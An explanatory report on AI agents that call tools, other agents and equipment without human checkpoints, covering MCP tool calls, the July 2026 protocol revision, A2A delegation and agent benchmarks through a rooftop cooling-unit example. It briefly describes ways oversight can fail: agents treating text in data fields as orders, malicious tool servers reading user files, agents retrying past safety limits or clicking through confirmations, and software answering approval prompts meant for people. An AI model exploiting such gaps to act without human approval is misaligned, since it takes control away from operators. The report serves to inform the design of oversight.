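# AI systems that call other AI systems and control machines without a person in between

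## What it means for machines to act on each other without a person in between

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can act on other systems. Besides producing text for a person to read, as a plain chatbot does, an agent can search a database, change a file, place an order or adjust a machine. By February 2026, agents could work on their own for hours, writing and debugging code, managing email and shopping, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a notice from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST added that agents' practical value depends on how well they connect to outside systems and internal data.

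Those connections replace work that people used to do between one system and the next. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the older arrangement, in which a model without tools suggests a list of steps and the user becomes its "hands", opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. Once the model has tools, its output triggers those steps directly, and the user no longer sees what they would have noticed while doing them.

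### Agents, interfaces and checkpoints

Experts have not settled on one definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses a definition that is easier to apply to usage data. It counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. A program that makes a single request on command meets Anthropic's definition but barely meets IMDA's. The systems most relevant to machines acting on each other without a person in between meet both.

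Agents reach other systems mostly through APIs (application programming interfaces). An API is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. A parts supplier's API might require a part number, a quantity and a secret key that identifies the customer, and return a price and a delivery date. A human interface, by contrast, is the screen, form, control panel or conversation through which a person sees and operates a system. Many systems have both. For example, a cooling unit may have buttons on its front and an API that accepts a temperature as a number.

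Some AI agents operate an ordinary computer and browser, scrolling, clicking and typing as a person would, so a form with a "confirm" button may have no person in front of it. It helps to distinguish such an interface from a human checkpoint, which is a point where nothing further happens until a person has read, decided or acted. An alarm on a screen is a checkpoint only if the system waits for a person to respond; otherwise it is just a notice.

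### Software, other agents and equipment

Most of a model's actions take the same form, whatever they act on. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software carries it out. According to IMDA, an agent's tools include those that write to databases, perform transactions and control devices, and one agent can call another as a tool.

When an agent calls ordinary software, such as an accounting system, the receiving program follows fixed code. It accepts a well-formed request and rejects a malformed one, without interpreting the sender's intent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open set of rules for connecting AI applications to tools and data, is mainly for calls of this kind.

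An agent that receives a request from another agent has to interpret it, and may ask a question back, split up the job or misunderstand the request. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for these exchanges. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks a chatbot a medical question, which the chatbot then takes to an agent with specialist medical knowledge. The paper defines a "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so the chatbot is the medical agent's user. This definition is sensible, but under it a record that a "user approved" an action does not necessarily mean that a person approved it.

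When an agent drives equipment, its request ultimately goes to a controller, a device or program that reads sensors and operates motors, valves or switches. Researchers have tried using a language model as the controller. *From Detection to Action* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Song and colleagues in which, at each time step, the model received a description of the goal, some worked examples and the current sensor readings, and answered with an action such as a new thermostat or fan setting. Such actions have physical effects, which can't be restored from a backup the way database records can. If a room full of medicines was at the wrong temperature yesterday, correcting the thermostat today doesn't undo that.

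People confuse these cases partly because the boundary between them is invisible to the caller. A supplier's ordering API may have an agent behind it, and a call to a building's management software may shut down a compressor.

### A failing cooling unit

Suppose a cooling unit on the roof of an office building begins to fail at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The air leaving it is several degrees too warm, and the building's control system raises an alarm. Ordinarily, everything after that waits for people. An engineer reads the alarm at the start of a shift, checks the manual and the log book, perhaps climbs up to listen to the unit, and decides that the fan motor needs replacing. The engineer contacts a supplier, and a manager approves the purchase. Until the part arrives, the engineer raises the building's temperature setting by two degrees to reduce the load on the failing unit.

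Buildings still run roughly this way. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, describes facility teams that work from log books, scheduled inspections and work orders, and pass hard problems to trained specialists. The table compares the five human checkpoints with a version of the same chain that agents run from end to end.

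| Human checkpoint | The same step without a person | What the agent is acting on |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads the alarm | A building agent receives the alarm through an API and compares it with earlier readings | Ordinary software |
| The engineer decides what to do | The agent's model selects "replace the fan motor" | Nothing outside the agent yet |
| The engineer contacts a supplier | A purchasing agent asks the supplier's sales agent for a price and a date | Another agent |
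| A manager approves the purchase | The purchasing agent pays, because the price falls below a preset limit | Ordinary software |
| The engineer changes the temperature setting | The building agent sends the new setting to the controller | Equipment |

All five checkpoints are gone, and the systems order the motor before anyone wakes up. Somebody connected the systems months ago and set the spending limit, and somebody may read the log on Monday, but nobody has to approve the order.

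A company could also remove some checkpoints and keep others, but this can make the remaining ones less reliable. If only the purchase approval is left, the manager sees a request for a fan motor with a plausible reason attached. The request could look exactly the same if the real fault were a broken temperature sensor. The manager used to rely on an engineer's judgement when approving the purchase, but now relies on a diagnosis that no person has checked.

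Products on sale in late 2026 cover parts of this chain. Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026), a trade-press account of a product launch, describes two classes of agent from the building-software company Willow. Workflow Agents filter out low-value alarms, trace causes across systems, and generate and assign work orders. Control Agents adjust the equipment itself, and each customer chooses whether they recommend changes for approval or make them on their own. *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), from the same publication, reports that Honeywell's competing platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes and was in pilot use at six sites in October, including a hotel in Dubai and a shopping mall in Singapore. Customers can therefore already let these systems handle an alarm, diagnose its cause and change a temperature setting without a person. Neither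 company advertised a function for ordering parts from an outside supplier.

Published research provides less evidence for these systems than the marketing suggests. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Four reached the pilot stage, none reported sustained operation in a real building, and the reviewers judged none ready for immediate adoption by industry. The review predates both launches and covers published studies rather than commercial products, so it does not contradict Willow's claim to be live in 47 countries, but it does leave that claim resting mostly on the company's word. The one large saving in the launch account, nearly $4 million in a year at Dallas-Fort Worth airport, came from spotting failures early and deferring replacements. The same account describes acting on those findings as the next step.

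### What is old and what is new

Machines acted on other machines, with no person involved at the moment of action, long before language models. A thermostat compares a reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off. A retailer's inventory program sends an electronic purchase order to a wholesaler's program when a count falls below a threshold, and every field in the order has a fixed place and meaning. Trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone can watch, and they contributed to the flash crash on US markets in May 2010.

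Someone wrote the rule that each of these older systems follows. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so an engineer can list everything it will ever do. The trading program is far more complicated, but it still accepts only the data its designers specified, in the format they specified, so no one can change its behaviour by sending it instructions in ordinary language.

A language model differs on both counts. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes "workflows", in which models and tools follow paths that programmers coded, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or write a fixed path. Agents are useful for these problems because they choose their own steps, which also means their designers can't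 list their actions beforehand. An agent may also take different steps when it repeats the same task. Neubauer and colleagues cite a test in which a group of agents for optimising building systems gave different recommendations from one run to the next.

The other difference is that an agent can mistake other text for instructions. It takes its instructions in ordinary language, which also appears in supplier emails, equipment manuals and the notes field of an alarm. If the words "urgent, order twelve" appear in the wrong field, an agent might place the order, whereas a stock-control program would return an error.

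Designers cannot list the sequence of actions an agent will take, but they can limit it by choosing its tools and the permissions on each. A temperature tool that rejects anything outside 20 to 26 degrees will do so however the model arrived at the number. According to IMDA, most company systems combine fixed rules with some freedom. For rapid control in buildings, optimisers that calculate settings from a physical model of the building and controllers that learn by trial and error remain more common than language models. They send a number in a fixed format, much like a thermostat's signal.

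### Approval, supervision and review

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least three arrangements, which offer very different protection. Under approval, an agent can propose to buy a motor but can't spend any money until a manager agrees. Under supervision, an engineer watches the temperatures while an agent adjusts them, and can interrupt. Under review, someone reads the log afterwards and corrects what went wrong. Only approval is a human checkpoint in the strict sense, because the other two let the agent act without waiting for a person.

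Engineers have for decades graded how much control a person keeps over a machine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Feng and colleagues reduce the scale to five roles for an agent's user. An operator directs everything, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver responds only when the agent reaches a risk specified in advance, and an observer can only monitor. They treat the choice of role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step or let a program whose only tool is a calculator run unwatched.

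Supervision works only if a person is present and the process is slow enough to stop. An engineer who is asleep at two in the morning can't supervise anything, whatever the product's settings are. Reviewing an action afterward helps only if the action can be undone. A wrong temperature setting in an office causes a few hours of discomfort, but a company may never recover a payment to the wrong supplier.

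In a case that IMDA published, Dayos, a company that automates business software, built its internal IT help desk around that difference. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent writes a diagnosis and proposes a fix, and an engineer must sign off before anything runs. The agent does not act on the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes. However, the agent reads every incoming request and decides, without a checkpoint, whether to resolve it or route it to a person. The case gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well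 the design works.

### Why people remove checkpoints, and why others want them kept

Speed is the plainest motive for letting machines act on each other without a person in between. Neubauer and colleagues cite a four-agent system that cut the time an expert needs to build an energy model of a building from four hours to nine minutes, a gain that would mostly disappear if each intermediate step had to wait for a person. Cost and staffing are the next motives. Russo (2026), in *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*, reported that the building-software company Noda pitched its agents as a remedy for a shortage of building engineers and a way to cut operating expenses. In Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026), a Honeywell executive made the similar argument that owners must run more complex buildings, often with fewer skilled people. Machines also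 work at night. And at sufficient volume, people cannot check everything, which is why IMDA, a regulator that does not sell agents, calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale".

Anthropic goes further and argues against any rule that people must approve every action, because it would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in the question. It also has usage data showing that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Those users are mostly programmers, though, and Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a facilities manager has no equivalent way to test the purchase of a compressor.

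People who want to keep human checkpoints rarely want to keep all of them. IMDA would require human approval only for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and for behaviour that departs from the normal pattern. Neubauer and colleagues add two reasons for checkpoints that are specific to buildings. Operators need to be able to understand and override the controller, and someone has to answer for the outcome, which is hard to arrange when nobody can reconstruct why a setting changed. Feng and colleagues add that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill, and with it the ability to judge whether the agent did the task well.

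Anthropic and IMDA are closer than their emphasis suggests, since neither wants a person to approve everything. They disagree about what can replace approval. Anthropic wants a person to be able to step in when it matters. That is persuasive when a programmer is at a desk watching the agent work, but much less so for the cooling unit at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, when the agents can finish the whole job before anyone is there to interrupt.

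## How a model's text becomes an action in another system

A language model can only produce text. For a model to change the temperature in an office, another program has to find a request in that text and carry it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations are available and what input each one takes, and the model chooses when to use them. According to the guide, the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software around the model carries out the operations, so that software is also where a developer can make an agent wait for a person.

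### One tool call, step by step

In the office building with the failing cooling unit, the building agent is about to raise the temperature setting on the third floor from 22 to 24 degrees. It can do this because a developer has given it a tool, which the model receives as a short description:

```json
{
  "name": "set_cooling_temperature",
  "description": "Set the target temperature for one floor",
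  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "floor": { "type": "integer" },
      "celsius": { "type": "number", "minimum": 20, "maximum": 26 }
    },
    "required": ["floor", "celsius"]
  }
}
```

The model uses the "description" line, written in ordinary language, to judge whether the tool suits the job. The input schema lists the fields a request must contain, with their types and limits. The model never receives the code behind the tool, so if the description mentions one floor but the code changes the whole building, neither the model nor a person reading its request can tell.

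To use the tool, the model writes its name and two values. The program around the model wraps them in a message. In MCP's format, leaving out some routine metadata, the message looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "set_cooling_temperature",
    "arguments": { "floor": 3, "celsius": 24 }
  }
}
```

The receiving program checks that the tool exists, that both fields are present, that 24 lies between 20 and 26, and that the agent's credential (the key that proves what it may do) covers temperature changes. It then sends the command to the building's control system. None of these checks tests whether the change is a good idea. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes a model's requests fit the schema, but 24 and 26 both fit this schema, so the setting can't ensure that the model picks the better temperature.

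Next, the program adds the result, such as "Floor 3 set to 24°C", to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model might then call a tool to check the air temperature or change another floor's setting, or it might write a final message. The program keeps running tools and returning results until the model's output contains no more tool calls. OpenAI's developer guide describes much the same cycle.

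Failed requests go back to the model too. If the model had asked for 28 degrees, the program would have returned an error with the permitted range, and the model would probably have tried 26. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, recommends showing models such errors so that they can correct themselves. This works well for a date in the wrong format, but an agent that hits a safety limit may also just try again, whereas an engineer might have asked why the building needed 28 degrees.

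### Where a person could step in

A developer could involve a person at five points in this one call.

| Point in the call | Question for a person | What happens without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model receives the tool | Should this agent be able to change temperatures? | The model can use every tool the developer connected |
| After the model writes the request | Set floor 3 to 24 degrees? | The program sends the request at once |
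| While the building's system handles it | Floor 3 contains the server room. Continue? | The system changes the setting |
| When the result comes back | Does this look right? | The result goes straight to the model |
| Before the next request | Should the agent carry on? | The cycle repeats |

A person can stop this particular change only at the second or third question. Someone who approves the tool in advance has approved every temperature from 20 to 26, on every floor, for as long as the agent runs. By the time the result comes back, the building is already getting warmer.

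Asking a person for approval is optional. Anthropic describes the basic cycle in five steps, none of which involves a person, so a developer who follows them exactly will build an agent that acts without asking anyone. A single reply from the model can also contain several requests, so a developer who adds an approval step has to decide whether to show them to the person separately or as one question.

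Some tools run before the developer's application can ask a person for approval. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and certain code on its own servers. The model may search several times there, and although Anthropic limits the number of rounds, the application usually learns what the model did only afterwards.

*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) presents an agent with more than 40 tools for running laboratory equipment. Tools that only read data run automatically, but any tool that changes something needs the user's explicit approval. Under the same rule, the building agent could read temperatures all night on its own, but a person would have to approve any change to them.

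### Hosts, clients and servers

Without a shared format, a company connecting five AI applications to ten systems might have to write fifty connections. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as open source in November 2024 so that each system could offer its tools in one format to any application that supports the protocol.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat app or the building agent. It keeps the conversation and handles the user's decisions about permissions. A server offers tools, so the building might have one server for cooling and another for work orders. A client is the component inside the host that communicates with one server. A server can run on a distant machine or be a small program on the user's laptop.

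A client sends a `tools/list` message to find out which tools a server offers, and gets back descriptions like the one above. It sends `tools/call` to use a tool. The server never receives the whole conversation. This protects privacy, since a parts supplier's server doesn't need the building's budget. But it also means the cooling server receives a floor and a number without the alarm that prompted them, so it has little basis for checking whether the change makes sense. The host has both the request and the reason for it, so it is the natural place to ask a person about the change.

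The list of tools can change. Someone who approved a connection in March may never have looked at a tool that the server's owner added in June. Servers can attach notes on how a tool behaves, but the specification requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host that skips approval for any tool marked as read-only relies on the server's owner to have marked it honestly. The laboratory agent mostly avoids this problem because its tools are part of the same software.

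A server that offers only a narrow tool can still have broad access to the computer it runs on. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, quotes documentation warning that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". The temperature schema limits what the model can request, but it doesn't stop a malicious cooling server from reading the user's files.

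### "SHOULD always be a human in the loop"

The Model Context Protocol's official page on tools recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls. The 2025 specification (copy hosted by Glama, 2025) takes its definitions of the capitalized words from BCP 14, a standard reference for writing internet specifications. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, whereas MUST marks an absolute requirement.

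A product can conform to MCP without ever asking a person to approve an action. For products that do ask, the protocol doesn't specify what the approval screen must show. One product might show the exact temperature and floor, while another shows only "Allow building tool?" with a checkbox for "always".

Most of the requirements on the same page apply to the server, which must check inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call it and clean up its outputs. The page recommends, but does not require, the measures that would involve a person. The client should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The page recommends confirmation prompts for "operations" in one place but only for "sensitive operations" in another, so a developer has to decide whether a two-degree change on one floor is sensitive.

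The overview in early versions of the specification used stricter wording, saying that hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before using any tool. It also acknowledged that the protocol itself could not enforce this, which seems right. The metadata required with each request covers the protocol version and the features the client supports, and the client's identity is only recommended. No required field records that a person agreed, and if one did, the server would have to trust the client's report.

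A real requirement would still give customers and auditors a standard to hold vendors to. It would make the most sense for only high-stakes or irreversible actions, as IMDA proposes. But someone would have to decide which tools can take such actions, and a client can't rely on an unknown server's own labels.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

On 28 July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project released a revision of the protocol that it had earlier called the largest since launch. Most of the changes make servers easier to run at scale, but three affect how and when software can request input from a person.

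According to its list of changes, the Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and later requests could carry a session number. The protocol has removed both, and each request now carries everything needed to process it. If a purchase takes several calls, the server can issue an identifier for the shopping basket, which the model passes back with each later call.

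Without a protocol-level session, a server can't simply treat one approval as covering "the rest of this session". The specification advises servers that identify their callers to check authorisation every time a caller sends back a basket identifier. The host can still save a user's "always allow" choice and never prompt them again.

The second change concerns questions from the server. A server sometimes needs a confirmation or a missing detail in the middle of a call, and the specification's name for asking the user is "elicitation". Under the old design, the server sent its question back to the client while the original call was still unfinished, often over a connection that it had to keep open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide for Python developers, sums up the new design as "Return, don't call back". For the cooling request it would work like this:

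1. The client asks for 24 degrees on floor 3.
2. The server replies that it needs more input. It includes a question about the server room and, if it needs one, a coded note recording how far it had got.
3. The client obtains an answer.
4. The client sends the original request again, with the answer and the note, and the server changes the setting.

With this revision, the server no longer has to hold a connection open while an operator thinks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The database company Supabase, quoted in the release announcement, had wanted to ask users for confirmation but found this hard to support because its servers kept no sessions. It now plans to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. The revision should lead companies like Supabase to ask for human approval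 more often.

A server's request for confirmation doesn't guarantee that a human will answer. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the client gathers the information "from the user or other sources", so another program could supply the "yes". The server must not ask if the client hasn't declared that it supports such questions. Under the protocol's rules on elicitation, the client must also have declared support for the type of question, which can be a form to fill in or a web page to visit. If the client supports neither, the server has to refuse the request or proceed without confirmation.

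The coded note passes through the client, and a dishonest client could alter it, so the server must protect it against tampering if it affects what the server will permit. The specification also recommends tying the note to the original request, so that nobody can obtain a "yes" for 24 degrees and reuse it for 26. It recommends a short expiry as well, so an engineer who sees the question at seven in the morning may be too late to answer it. This is inconvenient, but an approval based on the building's condition five hours earlier would have little value.

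Sending a request twice can also have side effects. The newsletter TinyFish cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency warning that MCP does not directly enforce "idempotency", the property that repeating a request has no further effect. Setting floor 3 to 24 degrees twice is harmless, but ordering a fan motor twice may result in two motors. This can also happen when a connection breaks, because the client has to resend its request as a new one. The server's developer has to make sure the second copy does nothing extra.

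The new rules also let a server ask a question only while it is handling a client's request. According to Model Context Protocol's preview of the release, a user "is never prompted out of nowhere", because every question traces back to something the user or their agent started. But an engineer whose agent started the request at 2 a.m. may still be surprised by the question.

The third change removes two possible human checkpoints. MCP had a feature called sampling that let a server ask the client's model to write something. For example, a server that stores equipment manuals could send the chapter on fan motors to the building agent's model and get back a summary, without needing its own AI account. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) recommends letting the user see and edit the server's prompt before the model receives it, and review the model's answer before the server receives it.

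The July revision deprecated sampling, meaning it still works but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, a guide for programmers, advises them to have their servers call an AI provider directly with the server's own key instead. The manual server's prompt then no longer passes through the user's application, so the user can't review it there. From the host's side, the tool appears the same whether it looks up a page or has a model write one.

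These changes are arriving gradually. MCP Playground, which makes tools for testing MCP connections, reported about four months after the release that older clients could not connect to servers that accept only the new version. It advises developers of public servers to keep supporting both versions. Sampling will work until at least 28 July 2027.

### Direct calls, command lines and screens

MCP is one of several ways for an agent to reach another system. A developer can also write a tool that calls the system's API directly, give the model a command line, or let it operate a screen as a person would.

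| Route | What it can reach | What a checker sees | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool | Whatever the server's developer offers | A named action and its inputs | Misleading descriptions; too many tools |
| Direct API call | Whatever the application's developer connects | A named action and its inputs | Each connection needs its own code |
| Command line | Almost anything the user's account can reach | Commands or a program, sometimes long | A mistake can affect far more than the task |
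| Computer use | Almost anything with a screen | Clicks, typing and pictures of the screen | Wrong clicks; slow, long tasks |

Direct API calls follow the same cycle as MCP but without a separate server. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that developers define and connect to their own applications. Developers can make these tools as narrow as they like and test the whole path from request to result, but they must build and maintain each connection. MCP's recommendation to have a person in the loop doesn't apply to direct calls, so the developer decides whether to require approval.

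A command line is a text window for running programs. The model gets one tool, which runs whatever command the model writes. An agent can use it to edit files, install software and contact online services with curl, a standard program for sending web requests. Ordinary schema checks catch little, because almost any text is valid input. To change the temperature, the agent might write one short command that an engineer could read at a glance, or a forty-line script that adjusts each floor in turn, which few people would check properly in the middle of the night.

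Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*, recalls that interest in MCP surged in 2025, then faded when it became apparent that an agent with a terminal and curl could do most of what MCP did, more flexibly. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that existing MCP software typically loads full tool descriptions and results into the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, so a model connected to enough servers can run out of room before it finishes the job. An agent that writes code can avoid this by processing data outside the model and bringing back only the answer.

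Willison, a programmer who builds open-source data tools, has come back to MCP. He considers a command line with internet access "fraught with risk" and finds MCP tools easier to audit and control. They are also simple enough for small models that run on a laptop. His own MCP server for databases has three tools: one lists the databases, one describes their structure, and one runs queries, which for now can only read data. A reviewer can understand in about a minute what an agent limited to these tools can do, which would be impossible with a general-purpose terminal.

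The reply is convincing for narrow tools, but MCP doesn't require tools to be narrow. Willison demonstrates another server with a tool named "execute" that takes program code as input. The code runs in an isolated environment, which limits the damage, but a person approving a call would have to read a program, just as they would at a command line. How easily someone can check an agent therefore depends more on how broad each tool is than on whether the agent uses MCP.

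Computer use, in which the model receives screenshots and responds with clicks and typing, gives models the widest access to older systems. A building's control panel from 2009 may have no API, but if an engineer can operate it from a desktop computer, an agent might be able to as well. These actions are harder to check because a single action may be only a click at a certain position, which can't be interpreted without seeing the screen. An agent may also click through an "Are you sure?" box that would have made an engineer pause.

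### How widely agents use these tools

When it released the July revision, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people or agents use the software, since automated systems often download it again every time they rebuild a program. Anthropic also reported that its Claude apps listed over 950 MCP servers and that millions of people used them every day. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, reported on actual activity, saying that agents now make nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries.

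In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 by what they do. Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Tools for running buildings or placing orders are part of the remaining 33 per cent of tools and 10 per cent of downloads, along with everything else outside software.

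Over those 16 months, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27 to 65 per cent of usage. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or browser. Stein estimated usage from downloads of 3,854 servers and could not observe whether agents called the tools. Even so, a shift of this size suggests that developers increasingly want agents to act as well as read, often through tools that are hard to check.

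AI also helps to write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 per cent of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025. The true share may be higher, because a developer can use an AI assistant without leaving a trace in the published code.

### How often they succeed

The best models complete most test tasks that use MCP tools. The MCP Atlas test has 1,000 tasks that require an agent to combine tools from 36 real servers. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) listed scores of about 83 per cent in June for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The companies ran the test with different supporting software, so the small gap between their scores means little. Longer chains of work are harder. According to OpenAI figures relayed by MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent on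 AutomationBench, a test of multi-step automation, up from 18.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models' scores on command-line tests depend heavily on the version of the test. In June, R&D World (2026) reported scores as high as 88 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which left little room for improvement. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3, according to figures collected by the AI software company Vellum.

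By June, leading models had reached about 85 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use on ordinary desktop tasks. On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. Few people would watch an agent click for even 40 minutes, so supervising it in real time is hardly practical.

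Models have also become better at finding the right thing to click. On ScreenSpot Pro, which tests this skill, MindStudio reports a score of 92.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, up from 76.9 for its predecessor. If each click independently had a 92.7 per cent chance of being right, an agent would get ten in a row right a little less than half the time. This estimate is pessimistic for everyday work, because the test uses crowded professional software and an agent can often notice and correct a wrong click.

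A score that gives partial credit can also make an agent seem to finish more jobs than it does. On the August 2026 version of OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9 per cent with credit for partly completed tasks and 41.7 per cent under strict marking, figures that Vellum reproduces. The task files differ from those in earlier versions, so neither figure is comparable with OpenAI's. The strict score is usually more relevant for an agent working without supervision, because an agent that orders a fan motor to the wrong address might earn most of the marks in a test but still leave the building without a working fan.

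## How one agent hands work and permission to another

Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority to carry it out. When a manager asks an assistant to order a part, the assistant receives both together and can judge whether the authority fits the task. AI agents usually pass the two separately. The task is text that a model interprets, while the authority is a credential that ordinary software checks, usually without any information about the task.

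### Subagents inside one product

The simplest delegation happens inside a single product, where an orchestrator divides a job and starts subagents to do the parts. The office building's agent might start one subagent to read the cooling unit's manual, another to search two years of maintenance logs and a third to find a price for a motor. Each subagent starts with a fresh conversation that contains little more than the orchestrator's instructions. It then runs its own cycle of tool calls and returns a short result, which the orchestrator reads like any other tool result.

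Subagents can work at the same time, and the orchestrator doesn't have to fit the whole maintenance log into its context. But one model writes the instructions and another writes the summary that comes back, and either text can leave out something important. If the instructions request only "a price for a replacement fan motor", they don't tell the subagent that the diagnosis was uncertain. If the log recorded a faulty temperature sensor in March and the summary leaves it out, that fault will be missing from the orchestrator's context, and the person reading the final report won't learn about it.

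The easiest way to build a subagent is to let it use its parent's account and tools, but then the subagent reading the logs could also change the temperature. A developer can avoid this by giving each subagent only the tools it needs. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) similarly argues that, for personal assistants, several agents with separate access are probably safer than one agent connected to everything. A therapy agent, for example, needs to know a lot about its user but doesn't need to be able to message the user's colleagues.

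When one company runs all the agents in a product, it can read every conversation and shut down any agent. It loses both abilities when it passes work to a supplier's agent.

### From KQML to Agent2Agent

Researchers designed languages for software agents decades before language models. KQML, from the early 1990s, labelled each message with its purpose, such as asking a question or stating a fact, and kept the label separate from the content. FIPA-ACL, from later that decade, had labels for requesting, proposing, accepting and refusing. A program could tell a proposal from an acceptance by the label alone, as long as both sides used the labels the same way.

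Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Common protocols are meant to spare businesses from building a custom connection for every pair of agents, according to *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (Axios, 2026).

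A2A gives tasks, messages and results a standard format, but it doesn't label each message as a question, an order and so on, as the older languages did. The sender writes what it wants in ordinary language, and the receiving agent has to work out whether "we'll take one at that price" is a question or an order. Language models do this well enough to make the design practical, but relying on ordinary language makes permissions harder to check.

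### One request to a supplier

Suppose the building agent passes the purchase to the company's purchasing agent, which contacts a parts supplier's sales agent. The supplier advertises its agent with an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its website. A shortened card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Parts Sales Agent",
  "description": "Quotes prices and takes orders for cooling parts",
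  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Parts",
    "url": "https://parts.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://parts.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quote",
    "name": "Quote a part",
    "description": "Gives a price and a delivery date",
    "tags": ["motors", "fans"]
  }]
}
```

The card gives the address for requests, and a full card would also list the kinds of login the supplier accepts. A2A doesn't define what any skill means. A skill is a name, a description and some tags, so the purchasing agent's model has to judge whether "Quote a part" covers a fan motor for a rooftop unit. A2A has no standard directory of agents, so the purchasing agent must already know the supplier's web address or look it up in a catalogue that somebody maintains.

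The purchasing agent then sends its request:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Price and earliest delivery for one FM-220 fan motor?"
    }]
  }
}
```

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, "ROLE_USER" means only that the message came from the side making the request, whether a person or another agent.

The supplier's agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For anything longer, it creates a task with an identification number, and the task is always in one of nine states.

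| Task state | What it could mean for the fan motor |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's system has accepted the request |
| Working | The sales agent is preparing a quote |
| Input required | The sales agent needs to know the motor's voltage |
| Authorisation required | The sales agent needs a credential or an approval before it continues |
| Completed | The quote is ready |
| Failed | The supplier's stock system did not respond |
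| Cancelled | The purchasing agent withdrew the request in time |
| Rejected | The sales agent declined the request |
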